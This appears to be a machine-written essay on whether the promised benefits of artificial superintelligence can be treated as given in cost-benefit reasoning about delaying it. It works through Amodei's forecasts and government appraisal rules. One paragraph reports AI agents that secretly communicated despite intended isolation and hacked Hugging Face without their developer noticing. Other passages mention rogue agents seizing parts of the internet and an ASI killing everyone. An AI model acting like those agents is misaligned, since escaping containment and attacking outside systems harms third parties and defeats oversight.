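# Whether the benefits of artificial superintelligence can be assumed when weighing its harms and risks

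## The question and the terms needed to state it

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Nobody has built it yet, but several companies are trying to. Through the autumn of 2026, politicians and some of the companies' heads argued in public about whether to slow the work. Suppose a government could pass a law that delayed ASI by one year. Opponents of the law count the cures that would arrive a year late and the year of extra wealth people would lose. Supporters count the harms that waiting might avoid, including accidents with half-tested systems, job losses that come faster than people can find new work, and some of the risk that ASI kills everyone.

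Whether the law is a good idea depends heavily on what we assume about the world after ASI. If that world is certain to come and certain to be very good, giving up a year of it is an enormous loss, and almost any accident or layoff looks small in comparison. If it is one of several possible results, giving up the year is a smaller loss, and may be no loss at all if waiting makes the good result more likely.

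No actual proposal is quite this simple. Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants legislation that includes a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors, as he writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes the limit as a possible wait of 60 to 90 days, and reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligent AI outright. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, the British peer Lord Hunt backs a prohibition that would last until scientists agree that the work can be safe and the public supports it. One year is a convenient length to consider because it is long enough to matter to somebody with a terminal illness, but short enough that nobody has to treat it as giving up ASI.

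### What could happen, and to whom

The journalist Jesse Singal remarks in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that the term "ASI" has no precise meaning. Many writers argue instead about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any cognitive task a human can. The vagueness of "ASI" matters less than it might seem in the dispute over delay, since everyone involved has in mind systems powerful enough to cure or kill people on a very large scale.

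The end state is the lasting condition of the world after people have built and deployed ASI. The term covers good and bad outcomes, though people who appeal to the end state usually have a good one in mind. The enthusiasts in Prospect's *The sirens of the AI apocalypse* picture a world without disease or work, in which humanity moves beyond Earth and perhaps beyond biology. The economist Kaushik Basu, in Medias24's *The Promise and Peril of AGI* (2026), describes a different outcome that the same technology could lead to, in which billions of people have lost the labour income they live on, a tiny elite controls the machines, and authoritarian rule has replaced democracy.

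A path harm is a harm that occurs while people are developing or introducing ASI, short of a catastrophe that ends the process. In July 2026, for example, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) found a way to communicate with one another and hacked Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, and it did not notice until Hugging Face told it, as Singal recounts. The intrusion was serious, but the industry continued developing AI.

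Unlike a path harm, a catastrophe stops the process or throws it far off course. In The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026), Martin Wolf raises the prospect of rogue agents taking over large parts of the internet. That would be a catastrophe if payments, power grids and data centres stopped working for months. People could still rebuild afterwards, but they could not recover from an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future value. The standard AI example is an ASI that kills everyone while pursuing goals its makers never intended.

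Estimates of the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone vary a lot. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts it at about 50%. Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, puts the chance of extinction within the decade at more than 10%, according to Business Today's *Machine vs. man*. They may disagree less than it appears, because only Hubinger's figure has a deadline. Both figures are personal judgements by people who know the field, and there are no past cases to check them against.

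Job losses can be a harm of the path or of the end state. The Bulwark's *We Can Choose Not to Let AI Destroy Us* expects the economy to adapt if AI displaces white-collar workers over twenty years, but warns of a shock if it does so in five or ten, because workers without pay cheques stop buying what other firms sell. That is a path harm, because it depends on speed and ends once the economy has adapted. The loss of labour income in Basu's column would be permanent, so it is a defect of the end state. Anyone who starts from a wonderful end state and subtracts only the harms of the transition will miss it.

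An externality is a harm or benefit, whenever it occurs, that falls on people who had no part in the decision that causes it. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its agents, so the break-in was a negative externality. Amodei hopes that when a company publishes a new safety technique, its competitors will adopt it. That would be a positive externality, because the competitors' customers would get safer products without paying the inventor. Path harms and externalities overlap, but a developer that wrecks its own servers in a botched experiment suffers a path harm without imposing an externality. The delay law would also have externalities, since it would postpone cures for patients in countries that never voted on it.

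### Adding it up

The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. We can calculate this for the delay law, counting only deaths among the roughly 8 billion people now alive. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) weighs the roughly 170,000 deaths that occur every day against the case for waiting. That is about 62 million deaths a year. Suppose that a launch today has a 10% chance of killing everyone, that a successful launch would immediately stop all other deaths, and that a year of safety work would reduce the 10% to 9%.

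- Waiting saves 80 million lives in expectation (1% of 8 billion).
- Waiting costs about 56 million. The figure is lower than 62 million because some of the people who die during the year would have died in a failed launch anyway.

So the law saves 24 million more lives than it loses. If the year of delay adds only half a percentage point of safety, the law saves 40 million lives, which is fewer than it loses. If ASI would also prevent only half of ordinary deaths, the delay loses 28 million lives, and the law again saves more than it loses. All these numbers are invented except the death rate and the population, and nobody can measure extinction risk to half a point. But anyone who does this calculation has to estimate both the safety gained and the good that ASI would do, and it is easy to write "ASI stops all deaths" without noticing that this is an assumption.

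Cost-benefit analysis extends this kind of arithmetic to everything a policy changes. The analyst lists the people the policy affects, estimates what each gains or loses, expresses the gains and losses in a common unit (usually money) and adds them up. The analyst measures each gain or loss against a baseline, which is what the analyst assumes would happen without the policy.

Both sides of this dispute can get the baseline wrong. Luisa Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that companies could stop building more powerful systems tomorrow and everyone would keep the present ones, which she thinks could still transform science and medicine. Any cures from present models would arrive with or without the law, so its opponents cannot count them as losses. Supporters who credit the law with a year free of ASI are assuming that no other country builds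 it in the meantime. Amodei opposes a pause partly because authoritarian states might build it first.

Benefits and costs also arrive at different times. Analysts usually handle this with a discount rate, the yearly rate at which they reduce the weight of later benefits and costs. At a rate *r*, a benefit *B* that arrives in *t* years is worth *B*/(1 + *r*)^*t* today. At 3%, 100 units in 30 years are worth about 41 now, and 100 units in a century are worth about 5. The result depends heavily on the rate. At 1%, the 100 units in 30 years are worth about 74. One reason to discount is that later people will probably be richer, so an extra unit of consumption will benefit them less. Another is impatience, though many philosophers doubt that it should count when the later benefits go to other people.

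Deaths and illnesses can also be measured in a common unit, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). QALYs weight each year of life by its quality, with 1 for full health and 0 for a state no better than death. A treatment that gives an 80-year-old five more years at a weight of 0.8 adds 4 QALYs. An accident that kills a healthy 30-year-old who had fifty good years ahead removes about 50. When comparing the deaths that a delay to ASI causes with the deaths it prevents, an analyst who uses QALYs therefore considers people's ages and the quality of life that ASI would give them, rather than counting every death equally.

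The weighing also depends on whose lives are included. On a person-affecting view, one judges an outcome by what it does for people who exist or will exist anyway. On an impersonal view, the welfare of possible future people counts too, even if present choices decide whether they exist. The two views differ most over extinction. If a failed launch kills 8 billion people, the loss on the person-affecting view is chiefly the years those people would have lived, while on the impersonal view it also includes every generation that would have followed them. The views also differ over the year of delay. A patient who dies while waiting has lost everything on either view, but on the impersonal view, getting the benefits a year later matters very little compared with a human future of perhaps millions of years.

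### The two positions

Some people think a large enough end state should dominate the evaluation because it would outlast the path harms. They argue that if it lasts for centuries and reaches nearly everyone, its expected benefit outweighs a few years of accidents and layoffs, even after multiplying by a modest probability of success. They also argue that waiting until the path looks free of harm is a choice, and that people keep dying of ordinary diseases in the meantime. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen writes in a manifesto quoted by Prospect, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives." In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, LessWrong contributor wolajacy (2026) holds that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. People on this side can accept that path harms are real and matter to those who suffer them, while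 still claiming that the benefits are proportionally larger. This kind of reasoning is common in other fields, as when cities put up with years of noise and demolition for a railway that will run for a century.

Critics answer that this leaves out harms along the way and assumes the success it ought to show. In *Society Is Not Software*, Brad Littlejohn draws on the conservative thinker Edmund Burke to argue that the burden of proof lies on the innovator, because things are much easier to break than to put back together. On this view, a forecast of abundance cannot excuse damage to schools, jobs or self-government that is already affecting actual people. Some of them will die before any benefit reaches them, and others may live in places it never reaches.

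Another objection concerns consent. Eliezer Yudkowsky notes in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that advocates of a fast launch for the sake of the sick have not asked the sick, or the families and neighbours whose lives would also be at stake, whether they want it. This objection would stand even if the expected value of a launch were strongly positive.

The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. A careful defender of superintelligence multiplies the value of its eventual benefits by the probability of success, then subtracts the harms of getting there. Most critics would accept a good deal of disruption in return for a cure for cancer. The two sides still disagree about how high the probability is, whether any benefit can justify certain harms to people who never agreed to them, and what it means to take a benefit as "given".

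People who let the end state dominate don't always favour speed. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds, yet they are among the best-known opponents of building them now, because they expect a rushed ASI to kill everyone and destroy the benefits too. They call "now or never" a false dichotomy, but wolajacy thinks it is close to the truth, because AI progress depends on a run of investment that would be hard to restart, and a pause would therefore probably bring on an AI winter, a long collapse of funding and interest.

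Algebra shows how people who prize the same end state can disagree like this. Let *V* be the value of that end state, and treat every other outcome as worth nothing by comparison. If a launch now succeeds with probability *p*₀ and a launch in a year with probability *p*₁, then at a 3% discount rate launching now is worth *p*₀*V* and waiting is worth *p*₁*V*/1.03. *V* cancels, so waiting is better whenever *p*₁ is more than 1.03 times *p*₀, whether the end state is very good or unimaginably good. If the chance of success is 80% now, it has to rise above about 82.4% to justify the wait. wolajacy's worry adds a probability *q* that the delay becomes permanent, which multiplies the value of waiting by (1 − *q*). If a year's work would raise the chance of success from 80% to 90%, waiting is still better when *q* is 5%, but launching now is better when *q* is 10%.

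The choice between the person-affecting and impersonal views can also reverse the advice on delay. Bostrom's 2026 paper, which counts only people alive today, mostly favours short delays or none. His 2003 paper argues that on the impersonal view, even very long delays can be best if they lower existential risk.

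## What it means to treat a benefit as given

People who call the benefits of ASI "given", or say that they are coming anyway, may be making any of these claims:

- The benefit is certain. Under the policy that governments will actually follow, it arrives with probability 1.
- The benefit is conditionally certain. It arrives if there is no catastrophe, but a catastrophe might happen and would prevent it.
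- The benefit is policy-independent. Its probability, timing, size and recipients are the same under every policy we are choosing between, so it belongs in the baseline.

Each claim can be true when the others are false. Suppose launching ASI today would be perfectly safe and would definitely produce a cure for Alzheimer's disease. The cure is then certain if nobody interferes, but it isn't policy-independent, because a permanent ban on ASI would prevent it.

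Suppose launching an ASI today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, a year of safety work would reduce that to 15%, and any ASI that leaves people alive will find the cure. The cure is then conditionally certain, but it isn't certain, because a launch today has only an 80% chance of producing it. It also isn't policy-independent, because a law delaying the launch by a year would raise that chance to 85%.

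A benefit can also be policy-independent without being certain. Late-stage Alzheimer's destroys neurons, and perhaps no technology can restore the memories they held. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a cure is possible, and a proposed law would make AI companies publish accident reports without slowing them down. The chance of a cure is then 60% with or without the law, and the search for a cure could fail even if no catastrophe occurs.

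(Strictly, anything certain is also certain provided no catastrophe occurs. The conditional claim is only worth separating because the people who make it usually think that a catastrophe is possible.)

### Amodei on what is inevitable

Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, describes how good a world with powerful AI could be, but first explains why he and Anthropic usually talk about the risks instead. One reason is that he thinks his effort can make more difference to the risks. The basic development of AI and many of its benefits, though not all, seem to him "inevitable (unless the risks derail everything)", because market forces drive them. But the risks "are not predetermined", and people's actions can greatly change how likely they are.

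Given the words in brackets, he is claiming only that many of the benefits are conditionally certain, or close to it. Elsewhere in the essay he puts this more strongly, calling the risks the only thing standing between us and a fundamentally positive future.

It is harder to tell whether he thinks the benefits are independent of policy. He can't think they are entirely independent, because he believes that actions change the risks and that the risks could prevent the benefits. I take him to mean that actions make little difference to the benefits except by changing the risks.

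 If *B* is the benefit, *C* a catastrophe that would prevent it and *a* the action people take, then

P(*B* | *a*) = P(no *C* | *a*) × P(*B* | no *C*, *a*).

Amodei treats the last factor as close to 1 whatever people do, but thinks they can change the one before it, the chance of avoiding catastrophe. If he's right, his inference is good, because raising that chance from 80% to 85% raises the chance of the benefits by the same five points, while work on the last factor achieves almost nothing.

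The inference is much weaker if the last factor is lower. Suppose there is only a 70% chance that the benefits of a safe launch would reach most people. The overall chance is then 56%. Raising the chance of a safe launch by five points would bring it to 59.5%, but raising the chance that the benefits reach most people by ten points would bring it to 64%. Amodei hopes for progress in physical health, mental health, poverty, peace and governance, and work and meaning. Market forces are a decent reason to expect drugs that rich patients will pay for, but a poor reason to expect peace. He may be allowing for this when he writes "not all".

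Whether a benefit can be treated as given also depends on whose actions are being considered. Imagine five companies that could each build ASI, any one of which would go ahead if the other four stopped. Each can truthfully say that ASI is coming whatever it does, but the five together can't, and neither can a government that regulates all of them. Amodei is discussing what he and his company should spend their time talking about, and it's plausible that many benefits don't depend on that choice. Anyone who quotes him against a law that binds the whole industry needs the much stronger claim that the benefits don't depend on what the whole industry does. Amodei doesn't seem to believe this himself, since he now wants a legal speed limit.

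### Why a shared benefit cancels

Compare a fast policy with a slow one. Let *V* be the value of the end state, *p*₀ and *p*₁ the chances of success under the fast and slow policies, *h*₀ and *h*₁ their path harms, and *d* the cost of waiting, which only the slow policy incurs. Then

value of fast − value of slow = (*p*₀ − *p*₁)*V* − (*h*₀ − *h*₁) + *d*.

If the two chances of success are equal, *V* disappears. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which the end state is worth 100 and a failed launch is worth nothing:

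| | Fast policy | Slow policy |
|---|---|---|
| Path harms | 5 | 2 |
| Cost of delay | 0 | 3 |
| Score if success is certain | 100 − 5 = 95 | 100 − 2 − 3 = 95 |
| Chance of success if it is uncertain | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Score if success is uncertain | 80 − 5 = 75 | 85 − 2 − 3 = 80 |

When success is certain, the policies tie. The fast policy causes 3 more units of path harm, but people get the end state earlier, which is also worth 3. The 100 can't justify the extra harm, because people get it under either policy.

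When success is uncertain, the slow policy wins by 5, because five extra points of probability are worth 5 units. If catastrophe is the only way to fail, the benefit is still conditionally certain here. Somebody could therefore agree with everything Amodei wrote about the benefits and still prefer the slow policy. (The table is slightly unfair to the slow policy, since it charges the full 3 for delay even when the launch fails and there was nothing to wait for. Charging for delay only when the launch succeeds would raise its score to 80.45.)

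A path harm can be justified, then, only if the policies differ in the probability, timing, size or distribution of the benefit. A difference in probability can favour speed. If a pause would probably end investment, as wolajacy fears, the slow policy's chance of success might be 0.75 instead of 0.85, and it would score 70 against the fast policy's 75. A difference in size can favour delay, for example if a year of preparation raised the value of the end state to 104. Distribution is harder to score, because two policies can produce the same total even if one leaves most of the cures with a few rich countries.

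When success is certain, the best argument for speed is that people who wait a year lose a year of the end state. The loss from delay therefore grows with the end state's value. If the end state were worth 1,000 and the loss from delay rose in proportion, to 30, the fast policy would score 995 and the slow one 968. The large benefit matters here only through the 30 units lost by waiting, so a defender of speed has to justify that number and can't count the whole 1,000 in favor of speed.

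Comparing the fast policy only with never building ASI can obscure this. If never building ASI is worth 0, the fast policy beats it by 75 even when success is uncertain, and path harms of 5 seem small next to that gain. That may be a good reply to someone who wants a permanent ban, but it doesn't answer someone who proposes the slow policy, which scores 5 more than the fast one.

Critics of speed can make the same mistake in reverse. Of the 5 units of path harm under the fast policy, 2 would also occur under the slow policy. If those 2 units are layoffs that would happen no matter when ASI arrives, they are bad for the people laid off, but they aren't a reason to prefer the slow policy. They count only in a comparison with a policy that avoids them.

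Yudkowsky and Soares reject the assumption that the benefit is shared. They expect a rushed launch to kill everyone, so for them *p*₀ is close to zero and the fast policy has almost no chance of producing the benefit. They also think delay could do less harm than it seems to, and suggest preserving the brains of people who die in the meantime, in the hope that later medicine can revive them. That would reduce *d* if it worked, but nobody has ever revived a person this way. Their conclusion depends much more on *p*₀, and people who think a fast launch would probably go well will still see real harm in waiting.

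### What governments ask of their own analysts

Governments often compare policies this way, though usually with less at stake, and have written manuals for it. British officials use *The Green Book (2026)*, which took its current form in February 2026, and the UK government has withdrawn the earlier editions.

American agencies use Circular A-4, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, when they analyse regulations. In November 2023, the office published a revision of the 2003 edition. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the revision recommended a global point of view when deciding whose costs and benefits to include. Cordes (2026), who reviewed the draft for the office, records that the government rescinded the revision in early 2025. The 2003 edition is now back in force.

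Under the 2003 circular, an agency should consider using more than one baseline if several are reasonable and the choice between them matters a lot. To assess a one-year delay, it might use one baseline in which a foreign company launches ASI within the year anyway, and another in which nobody does.

The UK government calls its baseline "business as usual" and warns officials that continuing as we are has its own costs, benefits and risks, so it isn't the same as doing nothing. Intervention will look too attractive if officials exaggerate those risks, and not attractive enough if they understate them. For the delay law, business as usual is the present race between AI companies. That baseline includes the end state as an uncertain outcome, with whatever chance of failure the race involves.

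Officials must also separate "deadweight", the outcomes that would have happened without the proposal, from "additionality", the outcomes that the proposal brings about. Cures from present AI models are deadweight, and so are any cures from research on gene therapy and cancer vaccines, which Yudkowsky and Soares point out can continue without superintelligence. If these sources would produce 30 of the 100 units anyway, only 70 count as benefits of building ASI.

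A large shared benefit can also distort how analysts present their results. In the example with certain success, the fast policy's benefits exceed its path harms by twenty to one. That ratio is not a reason to prefer the fast policy, because the slow policy's ratio is also twenty to one, or 48.5 to one if the analyst treats the delay as a smaller benefit rather than a cost. The slow policy's net value is 95 either way. The UK government tells officials not to use a threshold ratio to decide whether to accept or reject proposals.

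British officials may use expected values for uncertain benefits, though their guidance describes the probabilities as often subjective. They should also take care with rare, extreme outcomes, which ordinary ranges tend to miss. One common measure is the P90 value, the cost that only one in ten comparable projects exceeds. If launching a superintelligence had a 9% chance of killing everyone, an analyst who reported only the P90 cost would leave out the possibility of extinction.

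Break-even analysis is useful when nobody trusts the probabilities. The analyst asks how far an assumption would have to move before the decision changed. The UK government calls this figure a "switching value" and requires officials to calculate it for the option they prefer. In the example with uncertain success, the fast policy becomes better than the slow one if the cost of delay rises above 8, or if the slow policy's chance of success falls below 0.80. Since the fast policy's chance is also 0.80, and each policy has costs of 5, the choice depends only on whether the delay improves the odds at all, which is easier to judge than whether the chance of success is 80% or 85%. Under a similar test in Circular A-4, an agency that can't put a number on a rule's benefits estimates how small they could be before the rule did more harm than good.

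Another reaction to uncertainty is to leave the benefit out. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency said it would stop putting a money value on the health benefits of certain limits on air pollution while it looked for better methods. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) reports the agency's explanation that its figures had conveyed more certainty than they deserved. The agency still planned to estimate how much pollution the rules would prevent. But if readers see a money figure for the costs and none for the benefits, many will treat the benefits as zero, which is itself a very precise estimate. Doubts about the end state of ASI are likewise a reason to multiply its value by a lower probability or to look for the break-even point, rather than to drop it from the comparison.

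### Correcting for optimism

The UK government also requires officials to adjust for optimism bias, the tendency to expect projects to cost less, finish sooner and do more good than they do. Officials must raise their estimates of costs and durations and lower their estimates of benefits. These adjustments should be based on the average error in past forecasts for similar projects.

When success is certain, cutting the value of the end state from 100 to 70 breaks the tie in favour of the slow policy. A year of the end state is then worth less, so the loss from delay falls from 3 to 2.1, and the slow policy scores 65.9 against 65 for the fast one.

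Supporters of delay should make the same correction. They are forecasting that a year of safety work will raise the chance of success from 80% to 85%, and research projects can also fall short. If the gain is only three percentage points, the slow policy's lead in the uncertain case shrinks from 5 to 3. If the delay also lasts two years instead of one and subtracts 6, the two policies tie at 75.

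We don't know how large the adjustment should be, because there are no earlier superintelligence projects whose forecasts we could check. The UK government publishes generic values for public bodies that lack their own records, but these are meant for ordinary government projects, and it would be unreasonable to apply them to a forecast of the end of disease. We can still use the rule to decide whether to raise or lower the estimates.

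The choice of discount rate raises a similar problem. British officials discount most costs and benefits at 3.5% a year for the first 30 years, but they discount effects on health and life at 1.5%, on the grounds that an extra year of life doesn't lose value as people get richer. At 3.5%, waiting a year for an end state worth 100 reduces its value by about 3.4, and the fast policy comes out narrowly ahead if success is certain. At 1.5%, the reduction is about 1.5, and the slow policy comes out ahead by 96.5 to 95. So whether we think of the end state mainly as wealth or mainly as health could settle a close case. Counting the benefits as health favours delay, even though speed is supposed to help the sick, because at a low rate a benefit loses little value by arriving later. The people who die during the year have to be counted separately.

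### Assuming success on purpose

A writer can still assume success for the sake of argument, as Amodei does openly. He describes what might happen if everything goes right, sets aside whether and when powerful AI will arrive, and concentrates on the five to ten years after it does. He also says his predictions could easily be wrong.

This is a sensible way to isolate one question. If he had lowered every medical forecast to allow for the risk of extinction, a biologist who read a low number couldn't tell whether he was pessimistic about biology or about AI. Holding the risk fixed lets biologists criticise the biology, and others can estimate the risk and combine it with his forecasts. Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing also uses conditional assumptions.

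British officials also treat some benefits as given. The UK government gives the example of extending a railway to a new town, which requires stations, track and signals. An official choosing between signalling systems should leave out the benefits of the railway, because they don't help to identify the best system. If several options have identical benefits, officials need only compare the costs.

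Assuming a benefit is no longer harmless when the options being compared affect the chance of getting it. If one signalling system is cheaper but has a 5% chance of never working, the railway might never open, so the official has to include the railway's value in the comparison. Fast and slow routes to ASI may also differ in their chances of success, and an analyst who assumes success under both ignores that possible difference. The assumption is fine in a study of what ASI could do for medicine, but a recommendation about how fast to develop ASI must account for the chances of success.

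Another difference is that someone has already made the case for the railway, so the official can ignore its benefits. People are still arguing about whether to build ASI at all, so there is no earlier appraisal to rely on. The UK government requires officials to explain their assumptions and support them with evidence when a proposal is supposed to bring "transformational change", meaning a radical and permanent change in how something works. A proposal that promises to end disease or poverty would qualify.

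## How well supported the promised benefits are

Amodei's inference works only if the benefits are close to certain once somebody has launched ASI without causing a catastrophe. The question is therefore how likely the benefits are in that case.

The promise that ASI will cure ageing is a good one to test, because it sounds like a single event but needs at least four things to go right:

1. The system can find a therapy that stops or reverses ageing.
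2. Trials show that the therapy works, and factories can make enough of it.
3. The people who need it can get it.
4. Whoever controls the system wants all of this to happen.

If each of the four steps has an 80% chance of happening and the steps are independent, the chance that all of them happen is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The cure would then be less likely than not, even though each step is likely.

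The steps probably aren't independent, though. If the people who control ASI care about everyone's health, they will set the system to work on ageing, pay for trials and subsidise the drug. Suppose there is an 80% chance that they care, and that each step has a 95% chance of success if they do and a 20% chance if they don't. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all four succeed is now about 65%. If we know only that each step has an 80% chance, the chance of all four could be anything from 20% (if no two steps ever fail together) to 80% (if they always fail together).

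Multiplying the probabilities also misleads when a step has a substitute. If drugs fail to stop ageing, doctors might replace worn-out organs instead. A backup that works half the time would raise the first step from 80% to 90%, and equally good backups at every step would raise the whole chain to about 66%. Multiplying also ignores partial success. A drug that adds twenty healthy years and reaches half the world would fail the list above but still do enormous good. And anyone who wants a low number can get one by splitting the promise into more steps, since ten steps at 80% each give about 11%. The list is more useful for finding the weakest step than for producing a final probability.

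### Amodei's forecast

Amodei has given one of the most detailed accounts of the benefits. He imagines "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work for weeks unaided, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He also considers what would limit how much this intelligence could achieve. A laboratory waiting for cells to grow may gain little from a cleverer biologist, just as an air force short of planes gains little from more pilots.

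He admits five limits. Experiments, hardware and people can only work so fast. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where researchers have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead. Laws, habits and ethics rule out some shortcuts, and physics rules out others. He expects AI to get around many of these limits over time, though not physics. He also thinks AI will probably help to build better AI, but that this will matter less than people imagine because the other limits will remain.

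Amodei thinks extra intelligence would help a great deal in biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as mRNA vaccines or the gene-editing tool CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in the field. The same few scientists often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Most such discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once. Amodei guesses that powerful AI would make them at least ten times as fast, achieving the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10. He is very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into one year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

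| Area | What he thinks could happen in 5 to 10 years | What he concedes |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all of it | Fast-evolving hospital strains may persist |
| Cancer | Deaths and new cases fall by 95% or more | Some rare, difficult cancers may remain |
| Alzheimer's | Prevention | Existing damage may be very hard to reverse |
| Mental illness | Cures for most of it | Conditions rooted in brain structure may be harder |
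| Lifespan | Doubles to about 150 years | Nobody may know yet whether it has worked |
| Poorest countries | Perhaps 50% of the health benefits arrive | This needs a huge effort |
| Economies of developing countries | Growth of 20% a year | This is a "dream scenario" |
| Peace and democracy | No strong reason to expect AI to favour them | AI may help propaganda and surveillance |

Some of the arguments are weaker than the forecasts they support. Amodei notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, and infers that human science would eliminate most cancer this century anyway. At that pace, the death rate would fall by about 64% in fifty years and 87% in a century, and a 95% cut would take almost 150 years. So the forecast needs a stronger basis than the trend, such as the drugs he hopes will catch cancer at its earliest stage.

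The CRISPR example is chosen in hindsight. We remember the neglected observation that led to gene editing and forget the many that led nowhere. A smarter biologist in 1990 might have seen what CRISPR was good for, or spent years on one of the other observations. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also predicts a century of technological progress in a decade, but it too assumes AI that can replace human researchers. The two forecasts share their most important assumption, so their agreement adds little support for it.

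Amodei is more persuasive on clinical trials. He argues that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any effect. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. This is a good reason to expect quick trials of a drug that cures a fast-moving cancer, but not of a drug for ageing, since nobody can show within five years that people who take it will live to 150. Amodei hopes that reliable biomarkers, measurable signs in the body of how fast someone is ageing, will let researchers test such drugs sooner, but those biomarkers would have to be discovered first.

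He is less confident about the later steps in the chain. He is surest that AI will find therapies, fairly sure that trials will follow, and hopeful that perhaps half the health benefits will reach the poorest countries within a decade. (The half is a share of the benefits rather than a probability, but it lowers their expected value there in the same way.) On who will control the technology, he thinks the triumph of liberal democracy is "perhaps not even likely" without great sacrifice. He also says that 20% annual economic growth would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per head in 5 to 10 years. Starting from his figure of $2,000, income per head would be about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, even with no population growth, so ten years is much more plausible than five.

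### The sceptical case

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft chapter for a book on AI ethics, doubts that superintelligence would solve the problems it is expected to solve. Bats, caterpillars and chimpanzees each have mental abilities that suit their lives, and nobody can place them all on one scale. The chapter concludes that intelligence has many dimensions, and that having more of it in general may not help with a particular task. A machine that excelled in every dimension could perhaps solve any solvable problem, but nobody knows how to build one, and it might take too long to compute its answers. A more limited machine would be easier to build but could lack the abilities the problem requires.

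This is a fair objection to the view that enough intelligence solves everything. It is much weaker against Amodei's claim that an AI better than biologists at the various tasks of biology would speed up biology, because that can be true even if no single scale of intelligence exists.

The chapter's argument is stronger on social problems. Poverty persists partly because many people and governments would have to act against their short-term interests to end it. A solution would have to work, be morally acceptable to everyone and arrive in time, and it may not exist. The chapter finds that enthusiasts rarely explain how superhuman abilities would produce one. The claim that ASI will fix the climate also lacks this explanation. Amodei partly agrees. He is less confident about economic growth than about medicine, and he suggests that AI could advise finance ministries but points out that governments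 would have to choose to listen.

Some of what the chapter says about existing systems is out of date. Its latest references are from October 2024, and its examples of what AI does well are producing plausible text, playing chess and predicting protein shapes. It says there is no good reason to assume that fluency in language can turn into scientific creativity, but this has now happened in mathematics, at least. The chapter also says that no system matches people at every task and that nobody has shown how to get from present systems to ASI. Those claims have held up better, though it is harder now than it was in 2024 to be confident that present systems can't lead to ASI.

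### What AI had achieved by late 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372. That is roughly 6% of the problems the model tried, which is still remarkable because professional mathematicians had failed to solve them. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026) and revised another 14 (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*).

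One of the most impressive results was a proof of a weaker version of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have since worked through the proof. Leech and his co-authors call the result unprecedented if true, and rate its practical use as "none".

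On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the full Riemann hypothesis with Claude, the company's AI model, and published about 17 million lines of code in the Lean programming language. No human could read all of that, but Lean's kernel, a small program, can check that every step follows from basic axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the kernel, unlike an AI model, applies rigid rules instead of making statistical guesses. Separate versions of it exist in several programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur in the others. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the code and declared "full confidence" in the proof. Within a week, Anthropic researchers had cut it to about 76,000 lines, and mathematicians at Waterloo and MIT had checked it independently, according to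 Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

A human expert did part of the work. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, reproduces a letter in which Alpöge says that he planned to combine two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. Even so, few people expected the result this soon. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction, had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems by the end of the year. These are seven famous problems, including the Riemann Hypothesis, that each carry a $1 million prize. One surprise doesn't discredit the forecasters, since unlikely things do happen, but it is a reason to be wary of the draft chapter's rule that, without extraordinary evidence,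 we should assume ASI is much more likely to fail us than to succeed. Missing evidence is a reason for wide uncertainty, which leaves both very good and very bad outcomes possible.

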